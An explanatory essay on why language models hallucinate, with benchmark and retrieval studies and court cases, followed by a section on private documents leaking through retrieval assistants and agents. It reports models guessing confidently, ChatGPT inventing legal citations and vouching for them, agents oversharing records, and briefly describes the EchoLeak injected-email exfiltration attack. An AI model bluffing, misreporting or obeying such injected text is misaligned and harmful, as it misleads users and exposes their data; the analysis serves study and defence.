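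The line between hallucination and lying is less clear than it used to seem. A lie requires the speaker to think the statement is false, and models have usable signals of their own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work by Kadavath and colleagues which found that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions, meaning their confidence roughly matches how often they are right. A model may therefore have some internal sign that an answer is doubtful and still give it without a caveat. This is closer to bluffing in an exam than to lying, because it doesn't require an aim to deceive.

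### Contradicting, adding, and being wrong about the world

Suppose a model summarizes a letter that says a meeting is on Tuesday but doesn't say where. If the summary says the meeting is on Wednesday, it contradicts the letter, which researchers call an intrinsic hallucination. If the summary adds that the meeting is in Paris, the hallucination is extrinsic. Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" slightly differently, for output that contradicts the training data or the outside world.

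A separate distinction is between faithfulness and factuality. A summary of a letter is faithful if it matches the letter and factual if it matches the world. If the summary adds that the meeting is in Paris, the addition is unfaithful even if it is true. If the letter has the wrong day, a summary that repeats it is faithful but false. A company whose assistant answers questions about its contracts mostly needs faithfulness, because a plausible rule from somewhere else may not be in the contract. Someone who asks a chatbot for a historical date has supplied no text to be faithful to and just wants the right date.

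### Why training on true text still produces errors

The best-known explanation of hallucination comes from Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech. Its first half concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that even a model trained only on true statements will generally produce some false ones.

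They begin with an easier task than writing, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Half of the statements in this test are true ones from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take the test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. One simply counts a statement as "valid" if its probability is above a cut-off, which Kalai and colleagues set at 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. They then show that

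err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, err_iiv is the share of statements it misjudges in the test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off and the share of the true text that does.

The proof is short. A model can misjudge statements in two ways, and each of them shows up in what it writes:

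1. It puts an error above the cut-off. Each such error has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so if the model misjudges a tenth of all errors like this, they make up at least a tenth of its output.
2. It puts a true statement below the cut-off. If a tenth of the true text is down there, a calibrated model also has about a tenth of its output down there. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, since there are |V| of them with a probability of at most 1/|E| each. The rest must be errors.

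The errors in step 1 are above the cut-off and those in step 2 are below it, so no error is counted twice. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up only half of the test.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a model that has learned only that the answer should be a date gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364, and every date falls below it, including the right one. The model therefore misclassifies every true statement and no false one, so err_iiv is one half. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

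A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would avoid these errors, but it would predict text terribly, and pretraining rewards prediction. Pretraining also tends to keep δ small, because if the model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the cut-off, scaling those probabilities all up or down would improve its training score. None of this depends on the model writing one word at a time, so a design that produced whole sentences at once would have the same problem.

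A model can also misjudge statements because it is bad at a task, not just because it lacks facts. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word as a few tokens, roughly D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

### Facts that appear only once

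Kalai and colleagues call birthdays arbitrary facts because no pattern lets you work out one from the others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) contrasts arbitrary facts with systematic facts, whose truth follows from underlying rules, and traces the distinction to earlier work by Kalai and Vempala. The volume and page number of a court decision are also arbitrary, which is one reason language models so often invent legal citations.

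Kalai and colleagues estimate how many arbitrary facts a model will be missing, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose that 20 out of 100 sentences about birthdays concern people who appear in only one of them. Then the chance that the next such sentence concerns somebody new is about 20%. If a model imitates this text, about a fifth of its birthday sentences will concern people whose birthdays it has never seen, and nearly all of those sentences will be wrong. This leads to the paper's main claim that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

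The exact theorem is weaker. With 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c (364 for a birthday), and N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples and a perfectly calibrated model, a 20% share gives a minimum of about 18%. With a million it gives about 8%, and with 10,000 the correction is so large that the theorem guarantees nothing. Pretraining corpora are enormous, so the headline isn't unreasonable, but one shouldn't apply it to a small specialist collection.

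### Tests that reward guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucination. One explanation for why some of it survives is that most tests mark an answer right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining.

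Their remedy is to charge for wrong answers and to say so in the question. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p should expect

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

from answering, and this is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 at this point, but its own formula gives 3.) A model with a confidence of 0.6 should expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it does better to abstain. Under ordinary right-or-wrong marking it should expect 0.6 from a guess and 0 from abstaining. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right beats saying "I don't know".

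A peer-reviewed version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 with an added experiment using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues tested four models from 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared each model's plain answers with its results under a simple precaution, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary marking, the precaution reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer seeking a high leaderboard rank would leave it out. When the question included the scoring rule, all four models scored higher with the precaution at every penalty tested.

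In the same experiment, with penalties of 3 and 9 points for a mistake, all four models scored below zero without the precaution, even though the question stated the penalty. They would have scored higher by never answering, so telling a current model to be careful is evidently not enough.

### How well the explanation holds up

In a talk, Vempala described the 2025 work *Why Language Models Hallucinate* as "entirely theoretical", so tests by other people matter. Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the most direct one in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, using very simple models that predict each word from the few words before it. As they raised the share of facts seen only once in training from 0% to 100%, hallucination rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The theory predicts this rise, but its headline claim would give a figure twice as high. The full formula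 allows for the difference because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the share of facts seen only once.

Miao and Kearns also made their models miscalibrated on purpose. Giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the training text, halved hallucination in some cases. This supports the idea that a model can hallucinate less if it is less well calibrated. The test used toy models, so the 50% reduction is not a forecast for commercial chatbots.

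Another worry is how the mathematics defines "true". *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's original 2024 framework, a fact is anything that belongs to the source of the training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia, so a correct scientific discovery would count as a hallucination but a falsehood in Wikipedia would not. The 2025 version instead labels statements valid or erroneous, and adds questions and "I don't know" answers, but it still assumes that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues argue, plausibly, that errors in the text would only make hallucination worse.

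Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable, though I think much of the dispute is about words. *The System Hallucination Scale* describes a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can be free of hallucination across all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system that never hallucinates would be easy to build. It would have a list of questions with known answers and a calculator, and would say "I don't know" to everything else.

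Xu and colleagues count any mismatch between the model's output and the correct answer as hallucination, so abstaining presumably counts too, whereas Kalai and colleagues treat abstaining as the way to avoid hallucination.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from benchmarks to behaviour. The *Nature* experiment shows that a scoring rule can change which system looks better, but not that developers would build more cautious models if the leaderboards changed. OpenAI and its competitors also choose what to reward in training, so they could penalize confident errors without waiting for anyone else's benchmark.

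### Why retrieval helps but does not end it

Giving a model the relevant facts reduces hallucination, as we would expect if missing facts cause it. The clearest measurement is in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026). With its reasoning mode off, gpt-5.4 answered about 56% of 1,000 short factual questions wrongly. OpenAI's retrieval product, which ran the same model over a store of 1,000 documents, got about 2% wrong.

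Their more interesting result came from a defect in the document store. Do Rosario and colleagues had collected one document for each question, and 18 of the documents turned out not to contain the answer. They kept these questions as a test of what a system does when its documents have nothing to offer. The right response is to decline. Each of three commercial products faced the 18 questions three times, which makes 54 trials:

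- CustomGPT.ai's product answered anyway in 9 trials (16.7%).
- OpenAI's answered in 12 (22.2%).
- Google's, running a Gemini Flash model, answered in 53 (98.1%).

Of Google's 53 answers, 33 were correct. The model had learned the facts in training, so these answers were true but unfaithful to the documents. That does little harm on public trivia. Do Rosario and colleagues suspect that the same behavior would produce fabrications about private contracts or medical records, where the model has no correct facts from training to use, but they did not test this.

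All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product least often answered questions it should have declined. They disclose this and have released their logs. The result is more believable because OpenAI's product came first on their main score, and CustomGPT.ai's was the only one not explicitly told to decline. CustomGPT.ai's lead over OpenAI in declining was also only one question out of 18, which is not statistically significant. The gap between those two products and Google's is far too large to be chance, but a company selling a cautious product has an interest in a test that rewards caution.

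Missing documents explain only some of the errors. Outside the 18 questions, nearly all the wrong answers from CustomGPT.ai's and Google's products came with retrieved sources. The search had typically found related material that did not settle the question, and the model answered anyway.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, looked at longer answers. They combined two search methods, BM25 (which matches keywords) and E5 (which compares embeddings), with four models to make eight systems. They asked these systems 317 questions about the GDPR, in English, and a national civil code, in French. They then split each answer into single claims and checked every claim against the evidence.

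Between 8.3% and 48.3% of answers contained at least one hallucinated claim, depending on the system and the body of law. The share of individual claims that were hallucinated was much lower, between 1.2% and 17.9%, because a long answer contains many claims and one hallucination is enough to count the whole answer. GPT-5 with keyword search made about 18 claims per answer on the GDPR, and 1.5% of its claims were hallucinated. If errors were independent, about 24% of its answers would contain at least one, and the measured figure was 20.1%. Most of the affected answers had just one hallucinated claim, which may be especially hard for a busy lawyer to catch because the claims around it check out.

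The better search method depended on which model used the results. Switching from keywords to embeddings raised GPT-5's rate on the GDPR from 20.1% to 36.2% of answers but lowered GPT-4's from 30.9% to 20.1%.

Questions with a false premise were particularly difficult. One asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, although the GDPR has no such requirement. A search for this will find passages about assessments, and a model that accepts the premise will base its answer on them. A legal expert wrote a further set of questions, including 26 about the GDPR that had false premises. All six systems that Das and colleagues tried did worse on these than on the other kinds of question.

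One limitation of these results is that none of the four models dates from 2026. Another is that it is hard to say how many of the hallucinations contradicted the evidence and how many only added unsupported claims. Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate that counts only contradictions. It should never exceed the looser rate, yet for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, the stricter rate is 16.6% and the looser one is 8.3%, probably because the two rates come from different comparisons.

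### The model or the system around it?

Retrieval is only one way text reaches a model. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studies a personal-assistant agent that has run since March 2026, with about 40 scheduled jobs. Wu describes 22 failures over eight weeks that set off no alarm. In four of them the user received a fabrication, and Wu traced all four to what the software had passed to the model.

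The first went like this:

1. A nightly job collected material from about 290 notes. One malformed character cut a request short, and the server returned an error.
2. A logging function wrote the error message to the channel that the program used for its results.
3. The program saved the message as if it were content from the notes.
4. A model whose task was to find themes across the notes received a batch of error messages, and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a site that hosts AI models, and there was no crisis.
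5. The agent sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

The most important repair was a single redirection operator, which sent the error messages somewhere else.

In the second case, a system alert ended up in the chat history, and 36 minutes later the model answered an unrelated question with instructions to change the computer's security settings. In another, the model saw a list of recent papers and inferred that the user's project had been publicly released. In the remaining case, a call to the model failed and a fallback script output leftover headings as a weekly review. The status file incorrectly recorded that a model had written the review.

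Wu concludes that the model "behaved exactly as trained" in all four cases, and that this kind of fabrication is a property of the system. That conclusion fits the script poorly, and the script isn't a hallucination if the term means content that a model presents as fact. In the other three cases, behaving as trained is a weak defence because, according to Kalai and colleagues, training makes models guess. A more cautious model could have reported that its input consisted of error messages, and the same misplaced log would then have led to a dull digest rather than a false one.

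An incident record should therefore list the misplaced log as the trigger of the invented crisis and the model's tendency to generate a story from it as the weakness. The operator can fix the log today, but only the model's developer can do much about the weakness. If the record lists only "hallucination", the operator may wait for a better model when changing one line of code would have been enough.

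Wu's study is weak evidence of how common this is. It covers one system with one operator, who classified the incidents with Claude, the Anthropic model that also drafted the paper. But it shows that some hallucinations have causes that no test of the model alone would reveal.

### Measured rates

The hallucination rates below measure different things, so no single number describes how often models hallucinate. All of the rates come from outside the companies that developed the models.

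| Test | Model | Rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | GPT-5.5 | 86% | Questions the model did not get right |
| AA-Omniscience | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 50% | The same |
| AA-Omniscience | Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | The same |
| Do Rosario and colleagues, no documents | gpt-5.4 | About 56% | All questions |
| Do Rosario and colleagues, with documents | gpt-5.4 | About 2% | All questions |
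| Invented species | 57 models | 0.5% to 92% | Replies about species that do not exist |
| Radiotherapy incidents | Four models | 11% to 61% | Cases analysed |

AA-Omniscience is a benchmark of factual knowledge from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model either gets wrong or declines to answer. GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86% and an accuracy of 57%, according to the website Live in the Future, which is a second-hand source. The model therefore got wrong or declined 43% of the questions, and 86% of that 43% means it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions, not 86%. That is still a lot, but the benchmark's questions are deliberately hard.

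The species test comes from *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, which asked 57 models, none newer than about the GPT-5 generation, to classify microbes with made-up names. Although the question explicitly allowed "NA" as an answer, about a third of all replies classified the non-existent microbe. The best model, gpt-5-nano, did so in 0.5% of its replies, and the worst, a small Llama model, in 92%. The radiotherapy figures come from *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* and cover models from 2024 and 2025 that analysed the causes of clinical incidents. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate and OpenAI's o3 the highest.

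Averaging these hallucination rates would be a mistake. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, did not pool its results, partly because the sources defined hallucination differently. A rate can be useful to a buyer if the test resembles the buyer's own use. It can't be multiplied by the number of chatbot users to estimate incidents, because most users don't ask the kinds of questions used in the tests, such as questions about invented microbes.

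### Who answered for it: two decided cases

In *Mata v. Avianca*, Roberto Mata sued the airline in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York in 2019. Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had brought it too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a reply. It invented decisions that supported Mata's case, such as *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without checking the citations.

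Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find several of the cases, and the judge, P. Kevin Castel, ordered the plaintiff's lawyers to provide copies. They filed what looked like excerpts from the decisions, but ChatGPT had produced those too. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it had replied that it was. This is a natural question, but the reply is close to useless as a check because it comes from the same process as the citation.

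In June 2023 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He accepted that lawyers may use reliable AI tools, but held them responsible for what they file. He found bad faith, largely because of how the lawyers behaved once they had reason to doubt the cases. They would probably have fared much better if they had admitted the problem after Avianca's first warning. OpenAI was not a party. Mata's claim failed because he filed it too late. Courts have since dealt with many more filings that cite invented cases.

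*Moffatt v. Air Canada* held a company responsible for what its public chatbot told a customer. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could apply for one within 90 days of the ticket's issue. He bought full-price tickets, flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and then applied. Air Canada refused because its policy, stated on a page that the chatbot had linked to in its reply, did not allow claims after travel.

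Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 it held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part was more reliable than another. He received about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, or about 812 with interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

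*Moffatt* may not have been a case of hallucination, though people often cite it as one. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. A language model may have made up the 90-day deadline, or somebody may have typed an old or mistaken rule into a scripted reply. The tribunal did not need to know which to rule in Moffatt's favor.

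## Leakage of private documents through retrieval

Retrieval leakage, unlike hallucination, can do harm even when the answer is accurate, because the person who asked was not supposed to have the information. If an assistant tells an employee that a colleague earns £62,000, and the figure comes from the colleague's salary letter, the assistant has leaked private information from the letter. If the model made the figure up, it has hallucinated, and nothing in the letter has leaked even if the figure happens to be right.

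A leak and a hallucination can look the same from outside. In August 2024 the security company Lasso looked into a claim that ChatGPT was exposing private code from GitHub. According to Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025), ChatGPT produced content for the repository by guessing from the repository's name, and its replies made this clear. If they hadn't, somebody could easily have reported a leak.

Retrieval leakage also differs from three other ways that private text gets out:

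- A model may recite its training data. The text is then in the model's parameters, so correcting the permissions on the original document does nothing. Retrieval, by contrast, gives the model access to data that were not part of its training, as the DSK, the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, points out in its guidance on these systems.
- A user may paste a secret into a chatbot. University Hospitals of Liverpool Group's *Copilot Chat launches* warns staff that entering patient information would count as a data breach, which they would have to log. Here the user discloses the information to the system, and no search is involved.
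- A thief may go after the document deliberately, perhaps by way of the assistant. Retrieval leakage needs only an ordinary question.

One leak can lead to another. If an employee pastes a customer list into a chat and saves the conversation in a shared folder, the assistant may index the folder and later give the list to someone else.

### How a document reaches the wrong reader

The file store or email system normally holds the access rules for its documents. A retrieval system searches its own copy of the text, so it needs the rules too, and it can fail to apply them in several ways.

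1. The index has no access rules. Indexing software often reads the file store through an account that can open everything. If it saves the text without the list of permitted readers, the search has nothing to check an employee against.
2. The rules in the index are out of date. Suppose the software refreshes them every Sunday night, and an employee leaves the personnel team on a Monday morning. The file store turns her away at once, but the assistant will answer from personnel files for almost another week.
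3. The rules are up to date but too generous. Years ago somebody shared a folder with the whole company because it was quicker than listing names. This is oversharing.
4. A document carries a confidentiality label that should keep it away from the assistant, and the software fails to apply the label.
5. A cached copy survives after the owner has made the original private.
6. The answer travels further than the document should. An assistant may post a summary in a channel with more members than the meeting had, or reuse a stored answer for the next person who asks. On a platform that serves many companies, a fault may send one customer's data to another.

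Oversharing is the hardest of these for an engineer to fix, because the software is working as designed. Sherwood Forest Hospitals' *M365 Copilot Pilot Acceptable Use Policy* states that Copilot only accesses information staff have permission to view, which is reassuring if the permissions are right. In Patient Safety Learning's *Copilot has arrived in the NHS*, a health worker describes logging in for the first time and finding HR folders, letters to patients about failures in their care, and files with sensitive patient information. The worker panicked, closed the program and wrote to the information governance team. The worker may have needed some of these files for the job, but evidently did not know that all of them were accessible.

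Before assistants, a folder shared too widely often stayed private in practice because nobody knew where to look. An assistant searches everything it is allowed to access each time someone asks a question, so it can bring up files from that folder.

### A worked example of access filtering

Suppose an employee in marketing, who is on neither the board nor the personnel team, asks what senior engineers at her company earn. The system compares her question with five documents, each short enough to be a single chunk, and passes the three closest matches to the model.

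| Document | Similarity | Who may open it | No filter | Filter before ranking | Filter after ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary file | 0.91 | Whole company, through an old mistake | Retrieved | Retrieved | Retrieved |
| Board paper on pay | 0.88 | Board | Retrieved | Removed | Removed |
| A colleague's salary letter | 0.84 | Personnel team | Retrieved | Removed | Removed |
| Pay policy | 0.79 | Whole company | Fourth, so left out | Retrieved | Fourth, so left out |
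| Recruitment guide | 0.62 | Whole company | Fifth, so left out | Retrieved | Fifth, so left out |

With no filter, the model receives three documents, none of which she should see. Filtering before ranking removes the board paper and the letter, so the pay policy and the recruitment guide take their places. Filtering after ranking removes the same two documents but does not replace them, so the model receives only the salary file. Filtering after ranking gives the worse answer to this question because the model never receives the pay policy, which the company wrote for employees.

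A late filter can also leave the model with no documents. If an employee may open 10% of the documents on a subject, and her permissions are unrelated to how the documents rank, the chance that the filter removes all of the top ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Some products then answer from the model's general knowledge, so preventing a leak can lead to a hallucination. Developers can avoid most of this by retrieving the top hundred documents, filtering those, and keeping the best three that remain. At 10% access, the chance that the filter removes all hundred is below one in 30,000.

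The drawback of filtering early is that the index must store the access rules, which can go out of date there. A late filter has only a handful of documents to check, so it can look up the current permissions for each one in the file store. A careful design would filter at both stages.

Neither filter catches the salary file. A filter compares the reader with the list of permitted readers, and the employee is on the list. The system has no record that somebody put her there by mistake. Software can look for suspicious combinations, such as a salary spreadsheet that the whole company can open, but it can't reliably determine which are mistakes. Someone who knows what the file is for has to correct the permission setting, and the index then has to pick up the change.

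Companies that can't review every folder may prefer to hide the risky ones from the assistant. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) recommends a Microsoft feature called Restricted Content Discovery, which hides chosen sites from Copilot. This would keep the salary file out of the assistant's answers, although an employee who found the folder some other way could still open it.

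### The Copilot label fault

In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat summarized emails labelled confidential because a fault kept it from applying the labels. Companies could set a data loss prevention rule to stop Copilot from processing any email or document with a given label. After Microsoft fixed the fault, Office 365 for IT Pros tested such a rule with a labelled email about a fictitious "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it could find an internal reference to the project but could not disclose the content. Even when the rule works, it may not hide that a message exists.

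Customers reported the fault on 21 January. Microsoft's advisory of 3 February attributed it to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, and the repair was still rolling out on 10 February. The fault therefore lasted at least 20 days, and possibly much longer, because the advisory gave no start date. As Office 365 for IT Pros observes, confidential messages normally end up in Sent Items, so this should have been easy to test before release.

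Sources disagree on whether anything leaked. In ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorized to see. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* calls this technically true but beside the point, because the question was whether the AI was authorized to process the emails. The AI-generated summary in the OECD monitor's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) claims that the fault "led to privacy breaches".

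Microsoft has the better case that this was not retrieval leakage, because Copilot summarized users' own emails and so told them nothing they were not meant to know. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* suggests that Copilot could also reach the rest of each email thread, including messages from other people, but the user would have received those too. The OECD summary does not identify anyone who saw somebody else's email. However, Microsoft is describing its own fault, so independent confirmation would be better.

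TechRepublic is still right that an important control failed. If a law firm had promised a client that no AI system would process the client's papers, the fault would have broken that promise even if nobody saw a document they weren't allowed to see. Microsoft also told ITPro that its "data protection policies remained intact". The settings may have been intact, but the software was not applying them to Sent Items and Drafts.

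### Private repositories in a cache

After ruling out ChatGPT, Lasso searched Bing for its own code and found one of its repositories in the index. Lasso had briefly made the repository public by mistake, then made it private again. GitHub now returned an error to anyone without permission, but Microsoft Copilot returned real contents from when the repository was public. Lasso concluded that Copilot was drawing on Bing's cache, the stored copies of pages the search engine had visited.

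Lasso then looked for other cases in four steps:

1. They took a public log of GitHub activity and listed the repositories that belonged to organizations and had been public at any time in 2024.
2. They tried to open each one. An error meant that its owner had deleted it or made it private.
3. They searched Bing for the missing repositories and extracted any cached pages.
4. They scanned those pages for credentials and for the names of internal software packages.

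Lasso reported finding 20,580 repositories from 16,290 organizations in Bing's cache, including more than 300 private tokens, keys and other secrets. These are the company's own counts, and it sells protection against this sort of exposure. The counts also don't measure what Copilot returned. Lasso demonstrated Copilot's behaviour on particular repositories. It's reasonable to infer that Copilot could have returned most of the others, but Lasso did not demonstrate this.

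Microsoft rated the problem as low severity and considered the caching acceptable. This view has some merit, because these repositories had all once been public and anyone could have copied them then. But an owner who makes a repository private can reasonably expect that nobody new will read it, and a password in it works until somebody changes it.

Within two weeks Microsoft removed the cached-page links from Bing and closed the web domain that served them. According to Lasso, people could no longer open the cached pages, but Copilot still could. In January 2025 Lasso used Copilot to recover code from a repository that had disappeared from GitHub. The code belonged to a tool for bypassing the safety measures of Microsoft's cloud AI, and Microsoft had taken legal action against the group behind it.

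Lasso's researchers got the counts by deliberately searching for exposed code. But Copilot could have exposed the same contents without an attacker, by returning them to a programmer who asked an innocent question about the project. The owners had already changed the permissions on GitHub, and that did not stop the exposure. They had to replace every exposed credential, and Microsoft had to remove the copies from every place that Copilot could read.

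### One customer's data in another customer's answer

Asana makes project management software. At the start of May 2025 it introduced an optional server that let customers connect language models to their Asana data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to tools. On 4 June it found a bug in the server. Asana warned customers, in a notice quoted by UpGuard (2025), that the bug "could have potentially exposed certain information" to other users of the server, including those in other organizations.

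Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports that the exposed data could include task details, comments and uploaded files, and that Asana estimated about 1,000 customers were affected. Exposure was limited to what the connected user had permission to see, so an administrator's connection probably put far more data at risk than a junior employee's. Asana kept the server offline from 5 to 17 June and reset every connection to it, according to SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025).

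This bug is closely related to retrieval leakage, although a model connected to such a server may request a particular task or project without ranking anything by similarity. The check that failed, which keeps one reader's documents apart from another's, is the same one that matters in the salary example. Asana's wording leaves open whether anybody saw another company's data. Under the OECD's definitions, the bug was certainly a hazard, but it was an incident only if somebody saw that data.

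Accounts of the event differ enough to mislead anyone who reads only one. SANS NewsBites calls the bug a vulnerability that someone "could have" exploited, which suggests that the danger came from attackers. Security Boulevard and UpGuard make clear that no outside attack caused it. Asana's status notices, preserved in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), describe twelve days of "maintenance".

### EchoLeak, where someone meant it to happen

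The EchoLeak attack of 2025, in which a crafted email could make Copilot send out a user's data, put much the same material at risk as the label fault did. An access filter would not have stopped it, because the user was entitled to read both the email and the private documents that Copilot could collect on the user's behalf. The disclosure happened later, when Copilot sent the data to the attacker.

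The two problems therefore need different defences. Against an attack like EchoLeak, developers can restrict where an assistant may send data and keep text from outsiders away from requests that involve private files. Neither measure would keep the salary file from the marketing employee, who receives it inside the company in answer to her own question. Correcting the sharing settings would protect it, but would not stop an attacker from taking documents the user is supposed to have.

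Tighter permissions reduce the damage in both cases. If a user can open 500 files instead of 50,000, an ordinary question can retrieve fewer files that the user shouldn't see, and a malicious email can expose fewer files of any kind.

### Leaks between agents

Most experiments on private data and AI agents involve an attacker. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) also measures leaks without one. In each of its 1,000 scenarios, drawn from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, an agent has a task, such as booking an appointment, and a private record. The records have a median of 29 sensitive fields, and the task typically requires about three of them. If any other field appears where it isn't needed, the run counts as a leak.

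In the main experiment, a coordinator agent delegated work to a second agent. El Yagoubi and colleagues checked the final answer, the messages between the agents, and their shared memory. Half of the scenarios contained no attack. The rest included weak attacks, in which someone had tampered with outside content that the agents would read, and strong attacks, in which the attacker controlled a component of the system.

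| Type of run | Runs | Leak in the final answer | Leak in messages between agents | Leak in shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2,485 | 26.6% | 69.3% | 46.4% |
| Weak attack | 1,234 | 28.4% | 70.6% | 48.2% |
| Strong attack | 1,230 | 26.8% | 66.3% | 45.9% |

Attacks made almost no difference to leakage, although El Yagoubi and colleagues report that they succeeded 79.9% of the time and raised the risk well above what misconfiguration produces. They count an attack as successful if any sensitive field leaks anywhere during the run. Since 69.3% of runs without an attack leaked through messages alone, most of those successes would probably have happened without an attacker.

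A smaller set of attack-free runs, across four popular software frameworks for building agents, had much lower rates, with between 28% and 35% of runs leaking in messages. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the gap to the attacks included in their main figure. That can't be the reason, because the attack-free runs in the main experiment leaked just as often as the attacked ones. The two sets must differ in some other way, perhaps in the tasks or the settings. Until that difference is identified, "roughly 30% to 70%" is a fairer summary than either number.

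The messages leak because the coordinator tends to hand over everything it knows about the task. In one healthcare workflow that El Yagoubi and colleagues examined, a scheduling agent returned an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing, but it had sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent for verification. Across all runs, with or without an attack, 41.7% had a leak inside the system but none in the final answer, so a test that checks only final answers would miss them.

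These rates measure over-sharing, not actual breaches. El Yagoubi and colleagues apply a strict rule that agents should use no more data than the task needs, and they note that over-sharing between trusted agents is not always a breach. It becomes one if the message reaches an outside service or a log that the wrong people can open. Even a leak in the final answer may go to someone who was entitled to the information but didn't need it. The agents also received the private record with the task instead of having to search for it, so the experiment is better evidence of agents passing on too much information than of faulty access filters.

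Leak rates varied widely among the models, which all date from 2024. With attacked and attack-free runs combined, Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 3.3% of final answers and 28.1% of messages, while Mistral Large leaked in 47.5% of final answers and 96.2% of messages. A language model judged most of the leaks, and a human expert agreed with 94 of 100 sampled judgments.

Filtering the final answer does not stop leaks in internal messages. On attack-free tasks chosen for their difficulty, an output filter cut leaks in the answer from 48% to 1%, but the rate of internal leaks stayed at 31%. El Yagoubi and colleagues then built a prototype that also removed unneeded fields from messages and memory. In 120 scenarios, some with attacks, it cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%. However, the agents completed 73.9% of their tasks instead of 78.6%, mostly because some tasks required them to share the data.

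### What data protection authorities advise

Data protection law can treat an accidental leak as a breach, so regulators have taken an interest in these assistants. Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, examined Microsoft 365 Copilot with the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), which ran a pilot to test its own readiness to adopt the product. NTNU's *Pilotere Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024) gives the findings and questions other organizations can ask before they switch the assistant on.

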